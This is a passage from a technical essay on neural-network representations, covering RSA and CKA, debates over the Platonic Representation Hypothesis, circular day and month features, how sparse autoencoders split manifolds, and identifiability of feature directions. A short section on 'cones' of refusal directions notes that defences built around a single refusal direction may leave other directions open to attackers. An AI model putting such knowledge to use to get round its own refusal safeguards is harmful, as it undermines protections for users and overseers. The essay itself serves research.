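| cat–truck | 20 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The ranks differ by one for two of the six pairs, so ρ = 1 − 6(1² + 1²)/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.94. The Pearson correlation of the distances is 0.95.

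Linear CKA starts from the centred Gram matrices K = X̃X̃ᵀ, where X̃ is X minus its column means, and computes

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors, and is 0.97 in the example.

Both measures are invariant to a change in overall scale. Linear CKA is also invariant to rotations, reflections and adding the same vector to every activation, as is RSA with Euclidean distance. RSA with correlation distance, the most common form, is not strictly invariant to rotation, although *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way. Correlation distance subtracts each activation's average over its coordinates, and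 a rotation can change that average, so the result depends slightly on coordinates that RSA's users consider arbitrary.

Spearman's ρ discards more information than CKA because it depends only on the order of the dissimilarities, whereas CKA also depends on their sizes and gives large ones the most weight. If network A had placed the truck at (20, 40) instead of (2, 4), RSA would still be 0.94, but CKA would fall from 0.97 to 0.74.

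Yamins and Nayebi describe a subtler difference between CKA and a version of RSA that correlates the off-diagonal entries of the two uncentred Gram matrices. Adding one vector to every activation can change this RSA score but never CKA, because CKA's centring removes the shift. Giving each input an extra coordinate that is zero for all other inputs changes only the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which CKA takes into account but this version of RSA ignores. Wu and colleagues note that the two measures become equivalent with suitable centring. In practice they agree only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison across many models in which RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of 0.64.

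Both measures are sensitive to stretching some directions more than others and to duplicating units, so two networks that compute the same function can get a low score. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA "by itself proves little". A linear CKA near 1 is more informative, because it guarantees that a rotation and a rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together.

The scores reflect real differences between networks. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models trained on the same images and tested how well each measure separated pairs with the same architecture and training method from other pairs. RSA separated the two groups by 3.95 standard deviations and CKA by 3.91. Linear predictivity, which fits any linear map from one model to the other, separated them less well, presumably because the fitted map removes differences in geometry.

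### A relation without a shared direction

The best argument for similarity structure would be a fact about a network that a list of directions misses. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, may have found one in Gemma 2 2B. A model that handles temperature correctly should relate "boiling water" to 100 °C and "icy water" to about 1 °C. It could do this with a direction that both members of each pair share, or by arranging the water words in the same pattern as the numbers, elsewhere in the space.

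The group computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 18 water words and for each degree from −20 to 110 °C. They then took differences between vectors, such as the step from icy to boiling water and the matching step from 1 to 100 °C. Matching steps were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so the two domains, words and temperatures, had no common "warmer" direction. The group then used RSA to compare each step with every other step in its own domain, and these similarities had a correlation of 0.62 between the domains. Randomly reassigning the words gave an average correlation of 0.31, which is above zero because two steps with a common endpoint resemble each other under any labelling.

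An SAE would not have revealed this connection, because "boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 most active latents. Cowley and colleagues still relied on directions to find the concepts, and every item they compared was built from them. They then used similarity to find how the concepts relate. They haven't shown that the model uses the matching arrangement when it answers questions about temperature.

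### Do separately trained networks agree?

If similarity structure is what networks learn, then networks trained separately on the same world should arrive at similar structures. Huh and colleagues suggested in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one is trained only on text and another only on images. In the theoretical part of their argument, an idealized network that learns which events occur together ends up with similarities that reflect how much more often two events co-occur than expected by chance. These statistics don't depend on whether the events are described in text or shown in images.

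The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Vision models received the images, and language models received the captions. For each item, the paper counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The overlap was modest in absolute terms. It was 0.135 for a typical pair, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B, which is between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

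In 2026, several groups reanalyzed this evidence and disagreed about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models get higher scores for reasons unrelated to their content. Chance-level CKA rises with the ratio of coordinates to inputs, which reached 8 in this data. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, the group shuffled the captions, repeated the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and took the 95th percentile s₀ of the resulting scores. For an original score s, the calibrated score is (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), or zero if s is below s₀.

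Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the global geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that the neighbours were local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small, two models may agree on a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. When the group enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to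 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself did not cause the drop. When the group instead counted the nearest 1% at every collection size, the overlap between vision and language models was stable. They concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

Their global scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, support the same conclusion. With long captions, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by RSA. The two measures differ, much as they did when the truck moved, because three broad patterns of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA.

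You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that the contrast between local and global had been confused with one between relations and distances. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. As a global measure of relations, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration and was above chance for all 204 pairs. They then gave shared links less weight if their lengths differed. Under a rule that cuts a link's weight to about 0.39 for a 10% difference in length, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. Some loss is inevitable under such a rule, but the rise with model size also flattened. On this account,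 models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, checked all three conclusions. A spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The tree is therefore also mostly a local measure and adds little evidence of global convergence. The group also found that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA, because the layers with the highest chance-level scores set the threshold for the best score, even when that score comes from a different layer. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the group used the middle or last layer of each network and kept the original preprocessing, the trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all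 four model families. But changing only the preprocessing could reverse the trend, and two of the families had just three sizes each. Shi, Han and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right given how much the results depend on the choice of layer and preprocessing.

Researchers also disagree about whether alignment keeps rising with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment with vision levelled off for recent models when capability was measured by reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the rise continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

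Language models also don't agree with one another on fine structure. Wu and Khosla compared 16 of them, adjusting RSA to give more weight to nearby pairs of sentences, which puts local and global agreement on one scale. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement grows with capability, not how high it is. Some of the global agreement may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones had 0.612. A high raw score can therefore reflect a shared architecture and shared inputs.

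Theory also gives a reason to expect distances to differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) summarizes results on how far training determines a representation. Contrastive training, which pulls related inputs together and pushes others apart, fixes a representation up to a rotation, so similarities should match. Training with cross-entropy, the usual way to teach a language model to predict the next word, fixes it only up to an invertible linear map, which can change distances by stretching some directions and shrinking others. Similarity structure may therefore also be partly arbitrary, though less so than coordinates.

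### Does matching structure fix content?

Even if two networks have the same similarity structure, it may not be clear which state in one corresponds to which state in the other. If four inputs lie at the corners of a square, there are eight ways to assign the inputs to the corners that keep every distance the same, so the distances alone cannot identify which corner represents, say, a cat. This is an old worry about colour. If the colours could be swapped without changing how similar any two of them are, their similarities could not determine which state is red.

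The objection depends on symmetry, but the structures that networks learn seem to be asymmetric. In the example of cats and trucks, suppose we didn't know which activation in B belonged to which input. Of the 24 ways to pair B's activations with A's, the correct one gives the highest RSA score, 0.94. The next best, which swaps the cat and the dog, gives 0.77. We can therefore recover the labels from the distances alone.

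Schnaus and colleagues (2025) did this with real models, matching image representations with words blindly by searching for the pairing under which the two similarity tables agree best. Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between the vector spaces of different text models without any paired texts. Training relied partly on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original. The translated vectors had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the true ones, and the researchers could extract information about the underlying documents from them. These results also weaken the earlier objection that Laakso and Cottrell's method needs known pairs of inputs.

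*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which such a match must exist. If text and images depict one world, and training pairs the same states of that world in both, then separately trained models of a certain kind learn the same representation up to a rotation. Finding the rotation without matched text-image pairs still requires the structure to be asymmetric, and probably requires more fine detail than vision and language models share. Koepke and colleagues note that Schnaus's group used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, each with only 100 object classes, and that blind matching doesn't scale to real collections of images and text.

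Even a perfect match between two networks doesn't settle what their states represent. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this question in *The Concept of Representation in ML* through Fodor's disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, the state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Finding the same state, with the same similarities, in a second network wouldn't settle which it represents. A match can transfer labels between networks, but it can't show that the original labels were right.

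Landau and Keren answer by appealing to a state's function. On the theories they favour, a state's content depends partly on how later parts of the system use it and whether that use leads to success. If later layers treat the state as representing a dog, and the network does well when dogs are present because of this, then the state misrepresents the badly lit horse. Showing this requires tracing what the later layers do with the state, which a table of similarities from a single layer doesn't record.

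## The case for groups of features

A single direction can only arrange things along a line, which isn't enough for some concepts. For example, a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. A circle keeps every day next to its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions. A table of similarities between the days would also capture the circle, but it doesn't give a value for a single input.

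An intermediate view explains a network in terms of groups of features. A group may be a subspace (all the weighted sums of a few directions), a manifold (a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a concept varies continuously) or a region of activation space with its own pattern of variation. As with a single direction, researchers can measure a group's value on each input (the activation's coordinates within the group) and change it. They find groups using pairwise statistics, by checking which features point in similar directions or vary together.

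### Testing whether a feature needs several dimensions

Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so finding a plane is not enough to show that a network represents something two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

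- **Separable.** The two parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- **Mixture.** On some share of the inputs, b stays at zero and only a varies. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. A synthetic irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and 18%, and a synthetic reducible one scored 0.37 bits and 64%. The days of the week in GPT-2 fell between them, at 0.95 bits and 48%.

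Neither score requires a continuous circle. If seven equally common days sat exactly on the corners of a regular heptagon, with nothing between them, the scores would be about 1.95 bits and 29%, both better than the scores for the real days.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues relied on how an SAE represents a circle to find candidates for the test. With two latents, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE must add a constant of (−1, −1), because latent activations cannot be negative. A point at angle θ then has activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which sum to 2 on average. With more latents, the SAE can spread their directions around the circle, so that only those near a given point are active. When they trained SAEs on an artificial circle, the sparsity loss was 1.93 with two latents and about 1.28 with ten. Training therefore favours many latents over two, and neighbouring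 latents then point in similar directions.

The search had three steps:

1. Cluster an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Project the rebuilt activations onto pairs of principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variance), then look for shapes or compute the two scores.

In GPT-2, the group sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. When the group ranked all the clusters by a combination of the two scores, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

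### Changing the day

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use these circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have them without being able to do this arithmetic.

The researchers intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day. They reduced the activation to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map day number a to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). They then moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. Otherwise, the model might have recovered the original day from a second copy elsewhere in the activation.

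In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle is therefore enough to determine which day the model counts from, at least in these prompts.

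In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in the plane picked out by the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as intervening in the ordinary probe's plane. The new answer led the old one in the model's output scores by an average of 2.01 with the SAE's plane and 2.58 with the ordinary probe. When the group applied the same two layer-8 probes in layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect. This is some evidence that the SAE found a plane that the model uses across layers.

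### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the circle was continuous. Phrases like "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday, as if the angle measured time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

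The group then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represented time of day along a separate direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the ring.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed at the angle of one of the days, so ambiguous prompts did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, subtracting the effect of the preceding words left seven separate clusters of activations. Steering around the ring at layer 2 also changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output,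 gave a smoother change, which may be why earlier researchers thought the ring was continuous.

These results count against reading the ring as a continuous dial. They don't contradict the results of the main interventions above, which moved activations from one day's point to another's. When Engels and colleagues tried points between the days, they recorded only the day that Mistral ranked highest, so that test cannot distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points. There is also some evidence of intermediate concepts, since "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral's SAE clusters, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues searched web text for intermediate points only at tokens that name one of the seven days, so they could not have found these. Colour or temperature would be a fairer test of continuity because, as they point out, a concept with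 a fixed set of values may be especially likely to look discrete.

### How an SAE divides a manifold

If some concepts lie on manifolds, SAEs have to represent them with latents that are each a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the linear representation hypothesis to include such concepts. It models an activation as a sum of points, x = m₁ + m₂ + …, with each point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds active at once. If every manifold is a ray, this model reduces to the ordinary hypothesis.

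A manifold has two relevant dimensions. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, the angle, but lies in a two-dimensional subspace. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent it:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace, and the same latents are active at every point of the manifold.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap, so one latent takes over from another as the concept varies.
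- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping patches, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They use the term "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which one has occurred.

To compare them where the right answer was known, the group built artificial activations from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions. The manifolds were six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments, and each activation was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. The group then trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when few latents were active, captured them at an intermediate number, and diluted them when many were active.

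Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked at around 4 active latents, while the groups of latents were easiest to recover at roughly 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain, because four of these shapes together span 10 to 11 dimensions on average, so 4 active latents are too few to capture them all at once.

The group studied concepts such as temperature, age, colour and year in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained SAEs of five designs. Reconstructing a concept's manifold took many more latents than its subspace had dimensions, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. For the year concept, some latents were active on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account by Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives an example from temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was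 active at one end of the manifold, and one about extreme heat was active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to the same scale.

Tiling could account for some of the problems with SAEs. Two SAEs can divide the same manifold into different patches, so their latents would disagree even if both had represented the manifold well. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that latents agreed only weakly across SAEs, while the coordinates that each SAE's latents jointly gave to points on a manifold agreed strongly. Steering with one latent might also fail because it pushes the activation off the manifold.

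The cuts depend partly on the SAE's design. Hindupur and others argued in 2025 that every SAE design has built-in assumptions about the geometry of concepts. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that top-k SAEs separated the days of the week by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty separated them with straight boundaries. Another kind of dictionary treats concepts as points and rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. This suits a single manifold, but not a sum of several. A point for a cold Monday fixes both the temperature and the day, so no subset of such points describes temperature alone.

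### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the distribution

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents are related once all the others are taken into account, and is zero if they are then independent. The group sorts latents into communities with strong couplings, positive or negative, and checks whether each community's activations have low-dimensional structure.

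A coupling can differ from a count of how often two latents fire together. Suppose that a latent for weather reports fires on half of all tokens. Latents for temperature and wind each fire with probability 0.8 when the weather latent fires and 0.2 when it doesn't, independently of each other in both cases. The temperature and wind latents then fire together on 34% of tokens, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. But the coupling between them is zero, because the weather latent explains the whole association. Each has a coupling of about 0.69 with the weather latent.

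Couplings can also be negative, which is useful for shattered manifolds. Suppose latents for Monday and Tuesday each fire on one token in a thousand and never together. Two unrelated, equally rare latents would fire together about once in a million tokens, so both pairs would have zero co-occurrences in most samples. With enough data, the fit gives the Monday and Tuesday latents a strong negative coupling and the unrelated pair a coupling near zero.

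The practical advantage of fitting an Ising model is unproven. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups cleanly, but so did conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. The correlation between activation strengths failed, as did the cosine similarity of directions. Nine latents is a very small sample, and the result doesn't favour the Ising model over a count that corrects for how often each latent fires.

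The full procedure did work on a larger scale, on an SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given them in advance. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

### Overlap or co-activation?

The failure of cosine similarity is surprising because Engels and colleagues had used it to find their circles. They had also tried Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which two latents both fire divided by the number on which at least one does, but found no comparably interesting clusters. The two groups therefore got opposite results when they compared latents by direction and by co-activation.

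The two results are compatible, since directions and co-activation can vary independently, as Suvorikova and colleagues proved. Which of them reveals a manifold depends on how the SAE has divided it:

| How the SAE represents a circle | Similarity of directions | Firing together | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by two perpendicular latents | Zero | On almost every point | Positive |
| Shattering into many patches | High between neighbours | Rare | Negative |
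| Dilution | Varies | Common for overlapping patches, rare for distant ones | Mixed |

In the second row, cosine similarity works and Jaccard similarity fails, as Engels and colleagues found. But cosine similarity needs enough patches. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. This is above the 0.5 threshold Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, so the seven form one cluster. With five latents, the similarity is 0.31, and the method would miss the circle.

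Differences between SAEs may also matter. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares latents for words that start with "a" followed by various second letters. Their median cosine similarity was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many latents to be active, so its size may not be the cause. Still, a method that works on one SAE can lose its signal on another.

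The choice of the nine latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in their paper, Bhalla and colleagues choose a manifold's latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explains most of what the previous ones left unexplained. This tends to avoid latents with similar directions. If they chose the nine this way, the choice itself partly explains why cosine similarity failed. A safer method would use both directions and firing patterns, and Engels and colleagues suggest linking two latents if they are similar in either.

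### Regions instead of latents

One can also look for groups without training an SAE. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and describe how activations vary within each. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ, whose columns are a few directions of variation. The model treats an activation in the region as

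x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where z holds the activation's coordinates within the region. The region's covariance matrix is therefore WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. This makes the method a compromise between first-order and second-order statistics, since it uses the mean of each region as well as its covariance.

The method has four steps:

1. **Start.** K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, supplies the initial centres. Shafran and colleagues used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each.
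2. **Fit.** Gradient descent adjusts the centres, directions, noise and region sizes to maximize the likelihood of the activations. The likelihood of one activation is Σ πₖN(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ), where πₖ is the share of activations in region k and N is the density of a normal distribution.
3. **Assign.** Each region's term in this sum, divided by the total, is the probability that the activation belongs to that region.
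4. **Locate.** The model estimates z, which gives the activation's position within the region.

For example, suppose there are two equally common regions in two dimensions, with noise variance 1. Region 1 has its centre at (0, 0) and varies along (3, 0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region 2 has its centre at (6, 0) and varies along (0, 3), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. The activation (4, 0) is closer to the centre of region 2, but region 1 varies more horizontally. The activation's squared distance from the centre, divided by the horizontal variance, is 16/10 = 1.6 for region 1 and 4/1 = 4 for region 2, so it belongs to region 1 with probability 0.77. Its estimated coordinate along (3, 0) is 1.2, so the reconstruction is (3.6, 0).

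A researcher can steer the model by replacing the activation x with (1 − α)x + αμₖ, which moves it towards a region's centre, or by adding Wₖv, which moves it within the region. One region in Llama 3.1 8B was centred on the word "National". Moving towards its centre promoted words such as "Museum" and "Institute". Moving along one direction within the region promoted sports leagues, and moving along another promoted committees and Congress. The fit determines each region's subspace but not the individual columns of Wₖ, because rotating them leaves the covariance unchanged.

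To test whether the method could locate variables that a model uses, the group intervened on them and checked the model's answers. In one benchmark, the variable was the continent, language or country that the model associates with a place. In the other, it was a pointer to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For both the SAEs and the regions, a supervised mask selected the relevant parts. The table compares them with two supervised baselines: a mask over the activation's coordinates, and DAS, which learns a subspace for the variable from labelled examples. Scores are accuracies in percent.

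| Model and variable | SAE | Regions | Mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
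| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the SAEs in all eight cases and the mask in five. DAS beat the regions in every case except continents, and by a wide margin for answer position. Shafran and colleagues trained their regions on the benchmark's training data and took the SAE scores from an earlier publication, so some of the regions' advantage over the SAEs may come from the training data.

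On Gemma, using only the centres hardly changed the scores for places but cut the score for answer position from 80 to 39. Facts about a place therefore seem to depend on which region an activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within its region.

A language model rated text steered with 250 random region centres and 250 random SAE latents for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. On Gemma, the regions had roughly twice the median score of SAEs. On Llama, they generally scored about a third higher, except in layer 8. They also beat differences of means in most settings. ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a steering direction, did better than the regions, as did telling the model which topic to discuss. Each unsupervised method was scored on its own concepts, so the regions may have done well partly because broad themes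 are easier to steer towards than narrow ones.

### A cone for refusal

Refusal may also correspond to a group of features, since Wollschläger and others reported cones of refusal directions in 2025. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. This fits refusal better than a subspace does, because a subspace also contains the opposite of each direction, and adding the opposite of a refusal direction should make refusals less likely.

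Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by taking the difference between two means, which is always one vector, so their method could not have revealed a cone. Their direction could be one of many inside a cone. A cone would also fit the result of Joad and colleagues, whose 11 refusal directions pointed different ways but had much the same effect when added. A defence built around one direction may therefore leave others for an attacker to use.

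### The reply from directions

The main objection to groups is that convincing examples are rare. Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and found three that were clearly interesting. In Mistral they looked through about 2,000 and found two. They could not tell whether multi-dimensional features are uncommon, whether most have more than two dimensions and so don't show up in flat plots, or whether their clustering missed them. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but they got most of their examples by choosing concepts that vary continuously and writing prompts that vary little else. Their examples establish that manifolds exist in Llama, but they can't be used to estimate what share of its features are manifolds.

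A second objection is that groups don't replace directions. A point on a circle is still a sum of two directions, weighted by cos θ and sin θ, and Engels and colleagues describe their account as a stricter version of the usual superposition hypothesis. But the group gives a reason to read the two weights together, because the projection of a weekday onto one axis of the circle has no natural name, and changing it alone would generally move the activation off the circle.

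Groups of latents also inherit the faults of the SAE they come from. If the SAE missed part of a manifold, grouping its latents will not restore it. Bhalla and colleagues accept this, and regard grouping latents after training as a workaround until someone designs a method for finding manifolds directly. The regions of Shafran and colleagues do not come from an SAE, but a researcher still has to decide which ones belong to the same concept. Emotions, for example, were spread over several neighbouring regions, including ones for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions that the team checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

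## What pairwise statistics can and cannot determine

Directions, groups of latents and similarity tables all come from the same matrix X, so linear algebra can settle part of the dispute between them. Any matrix of activations has a singular value decomposition

X = USVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. The diagonal matrix S holds the extent of the data along each of them, and each row of U gives one input's position along them, in units of that extent. Multiplying out gives

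XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ and XᵀX = VS²Vᵀ.

The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ keeps U and S but loses V, so we can't use it to recover how the cloud of activations is oriented. The covariance matrix, which is XᵀX/n if the columns of X have mean zero, is also a second-order statistic, but it keeps V and S and loses U. From it we know the cloud's spread in each direction but nothing else about its shape, because we don't know where any input lies within the cloud.

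### Rebuilding activations from the Gram matrix

Rotating X leaves K unchanged, a fact that the case for similarity structure relied on. Conversely, if two sets of activations with the same number of coordinates have the same K, then some rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, turns one set into the other. This is because K determines the length of every weighted sum of the activations. If the vector a holds one weight for each input, the weighted sum Xᵀa has squared length aᵀKa. The linear map that takes each weighted sum in one set to the sum with the same weights in the other therefore preserves length, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

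The three made-up requests show how to rebuild activations from their Gram matrix, which has rows (2, 3, 7), (3, 5, 10) and (7, 10, 25). Request A has squared length 2, so we can place it on the first axis at (1.41, 0). Request B has an inner product of 3 with A and a squared length of 5, so it must be at (2.12, 0.71) or its mirror image, (2.12, −0.71). If we choose the first, request C can only be at (4.95, −0.71). These points are the original activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 4) in a rotated and reflected coordinate system, where the directions for cooking and question run diagonally. By the same argument, a dictionary's direction-overlap matrix DᵀD determines all its feature directions up to one shared rotation or reflection.

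### Covariance leaves the directions open

Suppose the activations are X = ZDᵀ, where the columns of D are the feature directions and the feature values in Z are uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance of the activations is then DDᵀ. Replacing D with DQ, for any rotation Q, gives DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ, so the new directions fit the covariance equally well. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance is then the identity matrix, and rotating the whitened activations leaves it unchanged.

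Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the problem by counting. With d features in d dimensions, D has d² unknown entries, but a symmetric covariance matrix has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. This leaves d(d − 1)/2 numbers undetermined, which is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 8.4 million.

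The principal components of a covariance matrix need not match the feature directions, because principal components are always perpendicular and feature directions may not be. For example, suppose the features cooking, at (1, 0), and harmful, at (0.6, 0.8), have uncorrelated values with equal variance. The first principal component is then (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two features.

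Independent component analysis (ICA) gets around the problem by assuming that feature values are statistically independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes the usual procedure, which whitens the data and then looks for the one remaining rotation using higher-order statistics. One such statistic is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardized value, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that for independent features with variance 1, the excess kurtosis along a unit direction w is

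w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …,

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i. Its absolute value is greatest exactly on the axis of a feature with the largest |κᵢ|.

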